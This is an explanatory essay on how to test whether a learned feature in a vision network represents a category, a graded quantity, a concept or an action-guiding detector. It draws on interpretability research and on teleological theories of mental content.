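# Do perception networks encode features as categories? How to test what a learned visual feature represents

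## What a feature is and how vision networks learn features

An artificial neural network for vision is a computer program that turns the pixels of an image into an output, such as the name of an object, a caption or a movement of a robot arm, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers choose the order of the steps, and training sets the numbers used in them. There are usually many millions of these numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the network's score on some task. During this process, parts of the network come to respond to edges, curves, wheels or the heads of dogs, though nobody wrote rules for detecting them. Researchers call these learned responses features.

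Finding out what a given feature represents is difficult. The feature might sort images into classes, such as dog and not dog, or measure something that comes in degrees. It might work as a general concept, available for naming, counting and reasoning, or it might only trigger one action, such as swerving. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how the networks work.

### Layers, neurons and activations

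A colour image enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list comes from one neuron, which multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that image.

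A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Each neuron is one axis, but a researcher can also choose a direction that is a weighted mixture of neurons and measure how far along it the image lies. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, propose that features correspond to directions, with single neurons as the simplest case. Because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, "unit" is a safer term for whichever neuron, direction or small subspace is being examined.

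Much of what researchers know about individual units comes from one convolutional network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and applies the same weights at every position, so neurons at different positions respond to the same pattern. Each set of weights produces a map of where its pattern appears. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, which has 22 layers of this and similar kinds. The first layer produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 positions. The last convolutional stage produces 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 positions, and each position draws on a large part of the image. Averaging each of these maps gives 1,024 numbers for the whole image.

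The step from those numbers to an answer is a linear readout, and three numbers are enough to show it. Suppose an image produces the activations (2, 0.5, 1). The readout holds one set of weights for each class, say (1.5, −1, 0.5) for "dog" and (−1, 2, 0.5) for "car". Multiply and add:

- dog: 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3
- car: −1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5

The class with the higher score is the network's prediction. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the two scores into probabilities, here about 97% for "dog". InceptionV1 does the same with 1,024 activations and 1,000 classes.

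None of the three activations has to stand for "dog". The first might track fur and the second straight metal edges. The scores also change gradually as the activations change. If the first activation drops from 2 to 1, the score for "dog" falls from 3 to 1.5 and the score for "car" rises to 0.5, so "dog" still has the higher score. The network chooses a category only by comparing scores at the very end, and the activations underneath can vary smoothly. High accuracy on a classification test is therefore weak evidence that the network's units encode categories.

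### Patches and tokens

Many newer vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into activations for later parts of a system to use, are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds numbers that mark the patch's position. It also uses one extra token, the class token, that belongs to no patch. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' contents. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the class token serves as a summary of the whole image, and a linear readout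 can use it as input.

Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn nearly all of this from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into classes, were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images. The architecture also affects which part of the image a unit represents. In a transformer, a unit in the class token represents the whole image, while a unit in a patch token starts from one small square and then takes in information from the rest of the image.

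### What training rewards

Training selects among the computations that a network's architecture allows. A feature persists if it helps lower the loss, which measures how badly the network performs its task. Vision networks are most often trained on one of three tasks.

Szegedy and colleagues trained InceptionV1 to predict human labels for about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each with one correct class out of 1,000. The loss falls when the readout gives the correct class a higher probability. People supply the categories directly, although not always the expected ones. The classes are the finest divisions in ImageNet's hierarchy, so Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes, and there is no class for "dog". If InceptionV1 contains a unit for dogs in general, it formed as the network learned to tell breeds apart. The labels also act directly on the middle of the network, because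 Szegedy and colleagues attached two classifiers to intermediate layers during training and removed them afterwards.

**Making views of one image agree.** DINOv2, by Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, is a family of vision transformers that learned without labels or captions. The training program takes different crops of one photograph, perhaps the head of a dog and its hindquarters. One crop goes to the network in training, the "student", and another to the "teacher", a running average of the student's own earlier versions. Each turns its crop into probabilities over a large set of unnamed bins. The loss for the pair is

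L = −Σ p_teacher log p_student,

summed over the bins, which is small when the student puts its probability where the teacher does. A second part of the loss hides some patches from the student and rewards it for matching the teacher's output at those places. Further steps spread the answers out, since a network that gave every image the same answer would otherwise score very well.

This has the form of a classifier, but nobody names the bins or decides what goes into them. Human categories still influence the training indirectly, because Oquab and colleagues selected their 142 million training images from a pool of 1.2 billion by visual similarity to curated collections, including ImageNet. When they used 142 million random images from the same pool instead, the accuracy of a linear readout fell from 85.8% to 83.3% on ImageNet, and from 73.9% to 59.4% on a deliberately hard set of photographs.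 So curation helps a good deal on hard images, but the model learns most of the information about ordinary categories without it. The largest finished model reached 86.5% on ImageNet with its weights frozen and only the readout trained. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) later scaled the method up to 7 billion parameters. *UltraBench 2* (2026), an evaluation of vision models on ultrasound images, includes the smaller versions of that model as a strong general-purpose baseline.

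**Matching images to captions.** Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training makes each image's vector similar to the vector of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking the right text for an image out of 32,768 options. After training, a user can sort dogs from cats by encoding "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and checking which vector is closer to the image's. The text vectors play the same role as the readout weights in the example above.

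Captions supply categories more loosely than labels do. They name many kinds of things, but also colours, places, styles and whatever else people write next to pictures, with no fixed list. They also leave a lot out. OpenAI reports that CLIP did only slightly better than guessing when it had to judge the distance to the nearest car in a photo using a readout built from text alone. This may reflect a limit of the readout more than of the image activations. Oquab and colleagues trained linear readouts for distance on a standard set of indoor scenes, and the error was 0.541 for an open reproduction of CLIP and 0.344 for DINOv2. Both encoders therefore carry information about distance, a graded quantity, though neither was trained to report it, and DINOv2 carries it more accurately.

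Finished models like these differ in the amount and choice of training data as well as in the training task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the task. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of this problem by training a CLIP and a DINO (the forerunner of DINOv2) with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. Linear readouts on ImageNet were almost equally accurate, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO, but CLIP was better at telling car models apart, by 74.7% to 54.1%. They then collected pairs of images that one network placed close together and the other far apart. The pairs CLIP placed together tended to share a type of object or a piece of visible text, while DINO's tended to share colours and style. Pairs chosen for disagreement do not show how either network treats a typical image, and 10 million images is a small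 training set by current standards. Still, the results show that two encoders can support the same categories about equally well while grouping images by quite different properties.

### Two senses of "feature"

So far, "feature" has meant a learned response inside a network. Researchers also use the word for the thing in the image that the response is about. In the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher writing on the forum LessWrong points out that Olah and colleagues use it both ways. They write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network, but also that neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", and those heads belong to dogs. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle of a representation and the property it represents the content. In a network, the vehicle is a unit and the content is a property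 of the input. A feature is the unit together with the property it is taken to represent.

"The network has a dog feature" can mean that some unit is active when dogs are present, which a set of photographs can quickly establish. It can also mean that the network represents the property of being a dog, which is a far stronger claim. It is easy to mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the second. The same confusion arises when people say that two networks have learned "the same feature". Olah and colleagues point out that a detector of fur texture in one network and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies in another could have highly correlated activations and still differ in important ways.

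Their glossary adds a third use, in which a feature is any function that assigns a number to an input. Every neuron is a feature in that sense, so they reserve "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend asking separately which properties networks learn to represent and which parts of the network carry them. A unit's location answers only the second question, but the first requires an account of what ties a unit to one property rather than another, and philosophers have several competing theories about this.

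### A unit that responds to dogs

The first question quickly becomes hard in a real case. Neuron 409 in layer 4b of InceptionV1 is strongly active for photographs of dogs, and in the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asked whether it was a dog-head detector. It could equally detect snouts over a large area, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah then used an image optimised to excite the neuron, which showed a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement. This is evidence against the neuron detecting only fur or only a snout, but it does not show whether a fox would excite the neuron just as strongly.

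Now take a similar unit in a mobile robot's vision encoder. Its activation is high for every image in a folder of a hundred dog photographs, and every dog is close to the camera and facing it. At least five descriptions fit this result: the unit responds to dogs, to snouts, to fur texture, to an animal in the foreground, or to a thing the robot should steer around. The first row of the table shows what each description predicts for the folder, and the other rows show predictions for images outside it.

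| Image | Dog | Snout | Fur texture | Animal in the foreground | Thing to steer around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry dog, close, facing the camera | high | high | high | high | high |
| Hairless dog, close, seen from behind | high | low | low | high | high |
| Carved wooden snout on a far wall | low | high | low | low | low |
| Fur rug on a far wall | low | low | high | low | low |
| Goose, close | low | low | low | high | high |
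| Traffic cone, close | low | low | low | low | high |

All five descriptions predict the first row equally well, so the photographs in the folder are no reason to prefer any of them, and a thousand more of the same sort would not help. Someone who calls the unit a dog detector on this evidence is relying on what seemed plausible beforehand and on "dog" being the word that comes to mind when people look at the pictures.

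Knowing how the encoder was trained also doesn't tell us whether the feature represents dogs, snouts or fur, because they appear together in the training images too. Training on breed labels rewards attention to coats as well as heads. Training the encoder to give similar outputs for two crops of the same image rewards whatever the crops share. If one shows a dog's head and the other its hindquarters, they share being parts of one dog, but also colour, fur and lighting. Training on captions favours "dog" more strongly, since one word covers a poodle, a greyhound and a cartoon, but images with that word in the caption usually show a snout as well.

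"Thing to steer around" differs from the other four descriptions because it describes how to act on what is in front of the camera, not what is there. Training on labels, crops or captions doesn't reward steering, so a unit could acquire that role only later, when engineers connect the encoder to a robot and train the whole system to move. The unit may then respond to a goose or a traffic cone as strongly as to a dog.

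## What would make a feature a category, a concept or a guide to action

The robot's unit could be described as "dog", "snout" or "thing to steer around". "Dog" and "snout" are competing claims about which property the unit tracks, while "thing to steer around" is about how the robot uses the unit's activation. Even if the unit tracks dogs, its activation could either sort images into dogs and everything else or measure how doglike they are. A researcher can be right about one of these three questions and wrong about the others, so each needs its own claim that an experiment could show to be false.

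A claim about the property might be that the unit tracks dogs and not snouts. That claim fails if the unit doesn't respond to the hairless dog but does respond to the wooden snout. A series of pictures that turns a dog into a cat in ten equal steps can help show whether the unit sorts or measures. The activation of a category feature should stay nearly level, change abruptly somewhere along the series and then level off again, while the activation of a graded feature should change by a similar amount at every step. Pictures of dogs and teacups can't separate the two, because a unit that measures doglikeness will also give high values for the dogs and low ones for the teacups. A claim about use might be that the robot uses the unit only for steering. That claim fails if the robot also relies on the unit to count dogs or answer questions about them.

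A concept here is a category representation that can support many tasks and inferences. An action-guiding detector is a feature whose job is to trigger or shape one particular response, regardless of the class of things that activate it. It is difficult to define a feature's "job", and philosophers have debated the question mostly using the example of a frog.

### The frog's "bug detector"

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such fibres with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots would hide what the fibres were doing, so they set out to use a much wider range of objects, including things a frog would eat or flee from. Each frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, and the experimenters slid objects across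 it with a magnet held on the outside.

Lettvin and colleagues found four main groups of fibres. One group responded to sharp edges, another to moving edges and another to dimming. The fourth group, which they called net convexity detectors, responded when a small dark object entered the fibre's receptive field, the part of the visual scene it covers. A straight edge had no effect. In a field about 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees across produced a good response if it entered corner first, but none if it entered side first. Jerky movement worked better than smooth movement, and the fibre kept responding if the object stopped inside the field. The fibre did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved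 both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

These tests show that the fibre doesn't respond to light alone, to movement alone or to every dark edge. But they don't favour "bug" over "small, dark, moving thing", because the objects that worked so well were discs and other shapes on magnets. Frogs in the wild also leap at any object of about the right size that moves like an insect or a worm, and they will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

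Despite the word "detector", the response was partly graded. It grew with the curvature of the object's edge until the object was about half as wide as the receptive field. Lettvin and colleagues interpreted each fibre as measuring how much a stimulus has of the quality that most excites that fibre. The amount of contrast hardly affected the response, as long as the object was visibly darker than its background and had a clear outline. So a fibre's response can be graded along one dimension and nearly constant along another.

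The experiment provides much less evidence about how frogs use the signals from these fibres. The frogs lay still on a cork platform throughout, so nobody could see whether activity in a convexity fibre makes a frog strike. It plausibly does, but the evidence for this comes from what is known of frogs' feeding habits, not from these recordings.

Later philosophers disputed whether the frog's visual signal represents flies, food or small dark moving things. The answer determines what counts as a mistake. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its signal is false if it means "fly" or "food", but true if it means "small dark moving thing". To sharpen the problem, the philosopher Jerry Fodor made the unrealistic assumption that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small dark moving things and vice versa. A mechanism for catching one is then also a mechanism for catching the other, so its usefulness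 to the frog gives no reason to prefer either description. A folder in which every dog faces the camera creates the same difficulty for "dog" and "snout".

### What settles the content

If a signal represented whatever causes it, as the simplest theory holds, it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat is sometimes caused by a small fox. On the simple theory, her belief means "there is a cat or a small fox", so she is not mistaken. Teleological theories avoid this problem by appealing to functions. On the usual account, the function of a body part is whatever earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't do so, and a signal can likewise have the function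 of matching something in the world and fail to match it.

Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander all build on this idea, but they locate the function in different places. For Dretske, a state N indicates a condition F if F is certain to hold whenever N occurs, that is, if P(F | N) = 1. A state then represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Dretske saw a difficulty in certain ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria along the Earth's magnetic field, down towards the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The magnets' function doesn't settle whether they have then misrepresented where the mud is or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske replied that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing can represent it determinately,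 since no fixed list of nearby cues would then cover all the cases. That seems to leave a purely innate prey detector without determinate content.

Dretske's later version gives learning a more direct role. Learning recruits a state to control behaviour because the state indicates something useful, and this gives the state the function of indicating that thing. Of the three theories, this is the easiest to apply to a neural network, where training strengthens a unit's influence because its activation correlates with the right output, but the same difficulty arises there. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) presents it as a dilemma. If indication requires perfect correlation, the theory fits almost no real learning, because animals make many mistakes while they learn. If a looser correlation is enough, a bird's signal may correlate to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey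 and dark moving specks, and learning does not single out one of them.

On Millikan's theory, the content of a representation depends on how it is used. Every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it. Its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way it was selected for. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that flicks out the tongue is the consumer. Tongue-flicking helped earlier frogs because it brought them food, which happened when there was food where the signal occurred. So the signal means that there is frog food there, even though the eye cannot detect nutrition.

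A standard objection is that food alone was not enough for the frog to benefit. The fly also had to be free of infection, and no crow could be nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answers that for the signal to mean this, its producer must have the function of making signals that match that condition, and nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows. This reply rules out the absurd reading, but it relies on what the eye can detect, which is the consideration Neander puts first.

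For Neander, a visual system has the function of responding to certain causes, and its states represent those causes. The frog's visual system responds to a visible pattern and is not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. The signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no perceptual error. Error is still possible, since frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand. To keep the content from being only patterns of light on the retina, Neander adds the condition that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

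An example from the philosopher Paul Pietroski shows how far the two theories differ. He imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a pleasant brain state whenever they look at something red. The mutants climb a hill every morning to see the red sky, and so avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state represents a place free of snorf, while Neander's implies that it represents red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk straight up to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts her theory's implication and distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it.

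Suppose the robot's unit responds to a certain outline at close range, and training kept the unit because steering away from such outlines prevented collisions. On Neander's theory, the unit represents "that outline, close by", while on Millikan's it represents something like "obstacle here". No picture test will decide between them, because both theorists would expect the same activations. To apply Neander's theory, a researcher varies the visible properties of the input and finds out which ones the unit responds to. To apply Millikan's, the researcher has to work out which later parts of the network use the unit's output, and how. Most disagreements about what a network feature "really" represents will include one of this kind, so it helps to say which sort of content is at issue.

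Making content depend on history has another awkward consequence. Donald Davidson imagined a Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson that formed by accident. Because Swampman has no history of selection, the standard teleological theories imply that he has no contentful mental states, even though no conversation could distinguish him from Davidson. By the same reasoning, a network whose weights arose by chance would represent nothing, even if it were identical to a trained network that represents dogs and no experiment on the finished networks could tell them apart. Some philosophers accept this result, while others avoid it by defining a part's function by what it contributes now.

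Buckner instead proposes that a representation's content depends on future learning. The content is whatever the system reliably gets better at detecting as it corrects its prediction errors. On this view, if an animal sometimes mistakes a wax apple for a real one, notices the error and does better next time, its representation is of apples rather than apple-looking things. The proposal suits agents that keep learning, but it is harder to apply to an encoder with frozen weights, because it no longer learns from its errors.

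### Signals that describe and direct

Millikan also argues that the simplest representations both describe a situation and direct a response. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. The slap describes the situation (there is danger here now) and directs a response (take cover). Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu representations. The description is false if there is no danger, but it can also be true while the direction fails, as when there is danger and the other beavers ignore the slap. The frog's signal is also of this kind, since it means both "food there" and "strike there". So is a robot unit that means both "obstacle on the left" and "turn right".

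A unit can both describe obstacles and drive steering, so evidence that it does one isn't evidence that it doesn't do the other. But "pushmi-pullyu", the label for representations that both describe and direct, may apply too widely to be informative. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are of this kind, the core claims of teleological theories imply that all representations must be, which undermines a main reason for introducing the category. A useful test should therefore check not only whether a feature has both roles, but also whether other parts of the system can use the description without the response that usually follows.

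Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's approach to an artificial network. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and the algorithm learns it from the words that appear nearby in a large collection of text. Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this reading, the embedding for "dog" carries facts about where the word appears rather than about dogs. Mallory also distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, and argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond systematically to changes in what they represent.

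The same caution is worth applying to vision. An encoder trained to match two crops of one photograph may have units that people naturally call "dog", even though its training rewarded it only for capturing which image patches belong together. This extension of Mallory's argument is less secure than the original. It is fairly clear what produces and what uses the embeddings in a simple algorithm such as Word2Vec, the subject of an earlier Umeå University talk with the same title, *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*. A general vision encoder, however, may feed several different consumers, such as a classifier, a captioning model and a robot arm. Engineers' intentions also complicate the question, since people usually decide what an artefact is for.

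### Categories without concepts

A feature that isn't tied to a response may still not be a concept. The best-developed argument for this concerns how babies see colour. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, counts a representation as a concept only if it functions in reasoning, problem solving, deciding and similar kinds of thought. On Block's view, perception has its own categories, which don't need to function this way. For example, most adults hear "b" and "d" as different classes of sound without having any concept of a phoneme.

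The argument about colour has two empirical premises. The first is that infants see colours in categories. By four to six months, babies who have grown bored with one colour look longer at a new colour from a different category, such as blue after green, but show little interest in a new shade from the same category. They also move their eyes to a coloured patch faster when its background is from a different category than when the background is an equally different shade from the same category.

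The other premise is that these babies don't normally think about colour. In experiments by the psychologist Teresa Wilcox, an object passed behind a screen too narrow to hide two things, and a different object came out. Babies of four and a half months looked longer when a box went behind the screen and a ball came out, which suggests they were surprised. At seven and a half months they also reacted when a toy duck was replaced by a truck, but they didn't react to a red ball being replaced by a green one until eleven and a half months. Block concludes that younger infants have perceptual categories for colour but do not normally apply colour concepts, so a category representation need not be a concept.

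In *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, Green challenges both premises. The boredom experiments depend on memory of the earlier colour, so the categories might arise in memory rather than in perception. The eye-movement result avoids this problem because the patch and the background are visible together, but it shows only that infants are sensitive to the category boundary. Green argues that a visual system could have that sensitivity without representing the categories on either side.

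Green's alternative is that vision is biased towards a few focal shades, such as a typical blue and a typical green, so that nearby shades look closer to them than they are. In a simplified example, the focal shades are at 0 and 10 on a scale, and every other shade shifts a fifth of the way towards the nearer one. Shades 2 and 4 shift to 1.6 and 3.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.6. Shades 4 and 6, on opposite sides of the midpoint, shift to 3.2 and 6.8, so their gap grows from 2 to 3.6. Differences across the boundary look larger, but every value still stands for a particular shade rather than for "blue" or "green" in general. There is some evidence of this bias in adults, who judge a coloured square to be closer to a focal shade than it is, even when they can see it next to the colour wheel they are matching it to. Green claims only that the infant data fit both this account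 and the category account.

This reply relies on a strict standard for explicit representation, adapted from Dretske. Something represents a category explicitly only if it, or a separable part of it, represents the category and nothing more specific. The word "green" meets this standard, but a photograph of grass doesn't, because any part that shows the grass is green also shows its particular shade. Better discrimination across a category boundary, however precisely measured, is therefore not enough to show that any unit in a network represents the category. The unit should also carry little information about differences within the category.

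Green disputes the other premise by pointing to cases in which young infants do use colour. Wilcox and a colleague showed babies of seven and a half months a red container that poured salt and a green one that pounded a peg. The babies then looked longer when a red ball turned green. Block replies that the training may have led them to notice colour for the first time. Green thinks it more likely that they already had colour concepts and the training made them relevant, since acquiring a new concept would be a big step in one experiment.

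An experiment without any such training is harder for Block to explain. Kaldy and Blaser found colour differences and shape differences that attracted nine-month-olds' attention equally. They then hid an object behind a screen and revealed one that differed in colour or shape by a matched amount. The babies looked longer after both kinds of change, and the effect of colour lasted through three trials while the effect of shape faded after one. So Wilcox's younger infants may have failed to react because the colour change wasn't striking enough. Or they may have conceptualised the colours without comparing them, or noticed the change and not cared, since an object's apparent colour often changes when it moves into shadow.

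This seriously weakens Block's second premise, but it does not establish Green's preferred account. A baby who saw a yellow object go behind the screen and a redder one revealed could be surprised because it remembered the particular shade, so the result doesn't show that the baby used a category. Both sides also assume that expectations about hidden objects involve concepts, which Green grants for the sake of argument. The distinction between categories and concepts doesn't depend on whether babies are an example of it. The same method applies to networks. A network that ignores colour in one task may still represent colour but rely on a stronger cue, so an experimenter should match the cues in strength before concluding that a feature has no role.

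### Abstraction in networks and in the brain

Whether vision networks form anything like concepts depends partly on how they discard detail. In an earlier paper, *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks perform "transformational abstraction". Between the convolutional layers, pooling layers combine neighbouring activations, for example by keeping only the largest, so that a small shift in a pattern's position makes no difference. Over many layers, the activations become increasingly tolerant of changes in position, size and pose that don't affect what the object is. This explains well how a network could come to treat a greyhound and a poodle alike without anyone writing a definition of "dog". Such tolerance supports calling a feature a category feature, but it is much weaker support for calling it a concept, because a unit could be perfectly tolerant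 and still serve only one readout.

In *Methods for Identifying Emergent Concepts in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Tim Räz points out that researchers usually specify the concept they are looking for with a set of examples, like the folder of dog photographs, which does not determine what the concept is. Räz does not conclude that networks lack concepts, and thinks that researchers can reduce the problem by combining several methods and using artificial images whose properties they control. This seems right to me for working out which property a feature responds to, but more carefully chosen images still won't show what the rest of the network does with the feature.

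Neuroscientists face a similar question about the human visual cortex, parts of which respond more to faces, bodies, places or tools than to other things. In *Rethinking Category-Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex* (2024), Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues argue that behaviour is a better guide to what these areas do than the class of image that excites them. People look at a face to recognise someone, read a mood or follow a gaze, and each purpose depends on different visual properties. An area that prefers faces may therefore support several kinds of behaviour without having the function of sorting faces from other objects. The proposal is a framework for interpreting results and doesn't show that class membership is never represented. It does mean that a strong preference for one class of image, in a brain or a network, is compatible with quite different functions.

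### What each kind of feature should do

Four changes to an experiment on the robot's unit separate the possibilities. The experimenter can show the robot a different dog, show it the same dog in a different pose or light, ask it to count dogs while everything else stays the same, or require it to approach dogs instead of steering around them as before. In the table, the graded feature measures how close the nearest object is.

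| Feature | Different example | Different appearance | Different task | Different required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category feature for dogs | Stays high for any dog and drops sharply for a fox | Stays high | Stays high, but the new task may or may not use it | Stays high |
| Graded feature for closeness | Changes only if the new animal is nearer or farther | Changes only if the distance does | Still follows distance, but the new task may or may not use it | Still follows distance |
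| Concept of a dog | Stays high for any dog and drops sharply for a fox | Stays high | The new task can use it without retraining the unit | Stays high, and now leads to approach |
| Action-guiding detector for steering | Also high for a goose or a traffic cone in the way | Changes if the robot no longer needs to steer | Has little effect outside steering | Falls for dogs, or stops affecting movement |

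For the last column, an unchanged activation in a frozen encoder that sees only the image is not evidence against an action-guiding role, because the encoder's activations cannot depend on what the robot has to do. To test for that role, the experimenter has to look at how later parts of the network use the unit, or study a system that received the instruction or trained on the new action, as in experiments with robots.

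A feature can fit more than one of these descriptions. A category feature may also be an action-guiding detector if the class is simply "things to steer around". A graded feature may be one too, such as a measure of closeness that sets how hard the robot brakes. The frog's convexity fibre, which is graded in curvature and probably helps to guide a strike, may be another example. If Block's account of infants is right, they have category features that are not concepts. But a feature can't be both categorical and graded about the same property over the same range, although intermediate cases are possible. It may be categorical about one property and graded about another.

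A concept is by definition a category feature, and it can also guide action. A robot might use one representation of dogs to steer, count and answer questions. That representation is a concept rather than an action-guiding detector, because its use is not confined to one response. A measure of distance used for braking, grasping and describing a scene is neither a concept nor an action-guiding detector, because it is as widely useful as a concept but does not sort anything into classes.

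## Choosing what to examine: a neuron, a direction or a subspace

Before running any of these tests, a researcher has to choose a unit to examine. In a layer with 1,024 neurons, the candidates include each neuron, every weighted mixture of neurons (a direction), and every subspace spanned by a few of those directions. The choice can determine whether a feature looks categorical. Within one layer, a single neuron may seem to respond to unrelated things, a direction may look like a clean category, and a plane containing that direction may hold a continuous scale that includes the category as only one part.

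### The neuron that responds to cats and cars

Olah and colleagues found that neuron 55 in layer 4e, deep in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Neither "cat" nor "car" describes this neuron well, and "cat or car" is not a category that people use.

The usual explanation is superposition. If each neuron stood for one concept, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. A network in superposition represents more by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which may have negative activations, and three properties to represent:

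- cat face: (0.5, 0.87)
- car front: (0.5, −0.87)
- flower: (−1, 0)

The first neuron has an activation of 0.5 for either a cat face or a car front, so it looks polysemantic. A later layer can still tell the two apart by taking the dot product of the activations with each feature's direction. For a cat face alone, this gives 1 for the cat direction and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves only the cat feature.

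Properties interfere with each other when they occur together. If a cat face and a car front appear in the same image, their vectors add up to (1, 0), and the measurement for each drops to 0.5. If a flower appears too, the three vectors cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only for properties that rarely appear together.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, though. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If a cat face produces (0.7, 0.7) and a car front produces (0.7, −0.7), the first neuron responds equally to both, even though there are only two features for two neurons and their directions don't overlap. The other two are that the network represents properties non-linearly, so that no single direction corresponds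 to them, and that it represents things compositionally, without separate features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that don't match the neurons, researchers need a way of finding them. Most use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of amounts z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x by adding up learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on in those amounts. In a common version, training minimises

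‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0 and every dᵢ of length 1.

The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on the amounts, weighted by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Without the rule about length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the amounts and lengthening the directions to compensate. Another version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts for each input.

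The researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary contains and how many may be active at once. With a small dictionary, one direction may have to represent all dogs, while a large one has room for separate directions for terriers, wet noses and dogs on grass. Allowing fewer active directions favours ones that each account for a lot of the activation. Researchers can't use reconstruction accuracy to identify the right settings, because Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found that it kept improving as they enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active directions. So the number of categories a researcher finds depends partly on these settings.

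The information an autoencoder fails to reconstruct also matters. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured the effect on three tasks. Classifying images and outlining objects hardly got worse until the rounded activations captured only about 80% of the original variation. Estimating distance needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. Rounding errors may differ from an autoencoder's errors, but the result suggests that an autoencoder could preserve nearly everything needed to sort objects and still lose some information about distance. Someone who examined only the autoencoder's directions would then find better evidence for categories than for features that vary by degree.

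In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find these directions easier to interpret than neurons. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that also rebuilds activations from non-negative amounts of a few directions. They took 80 neurons from ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they selected the 300 images that activated it most, extracted ten directions from the layer's activations, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

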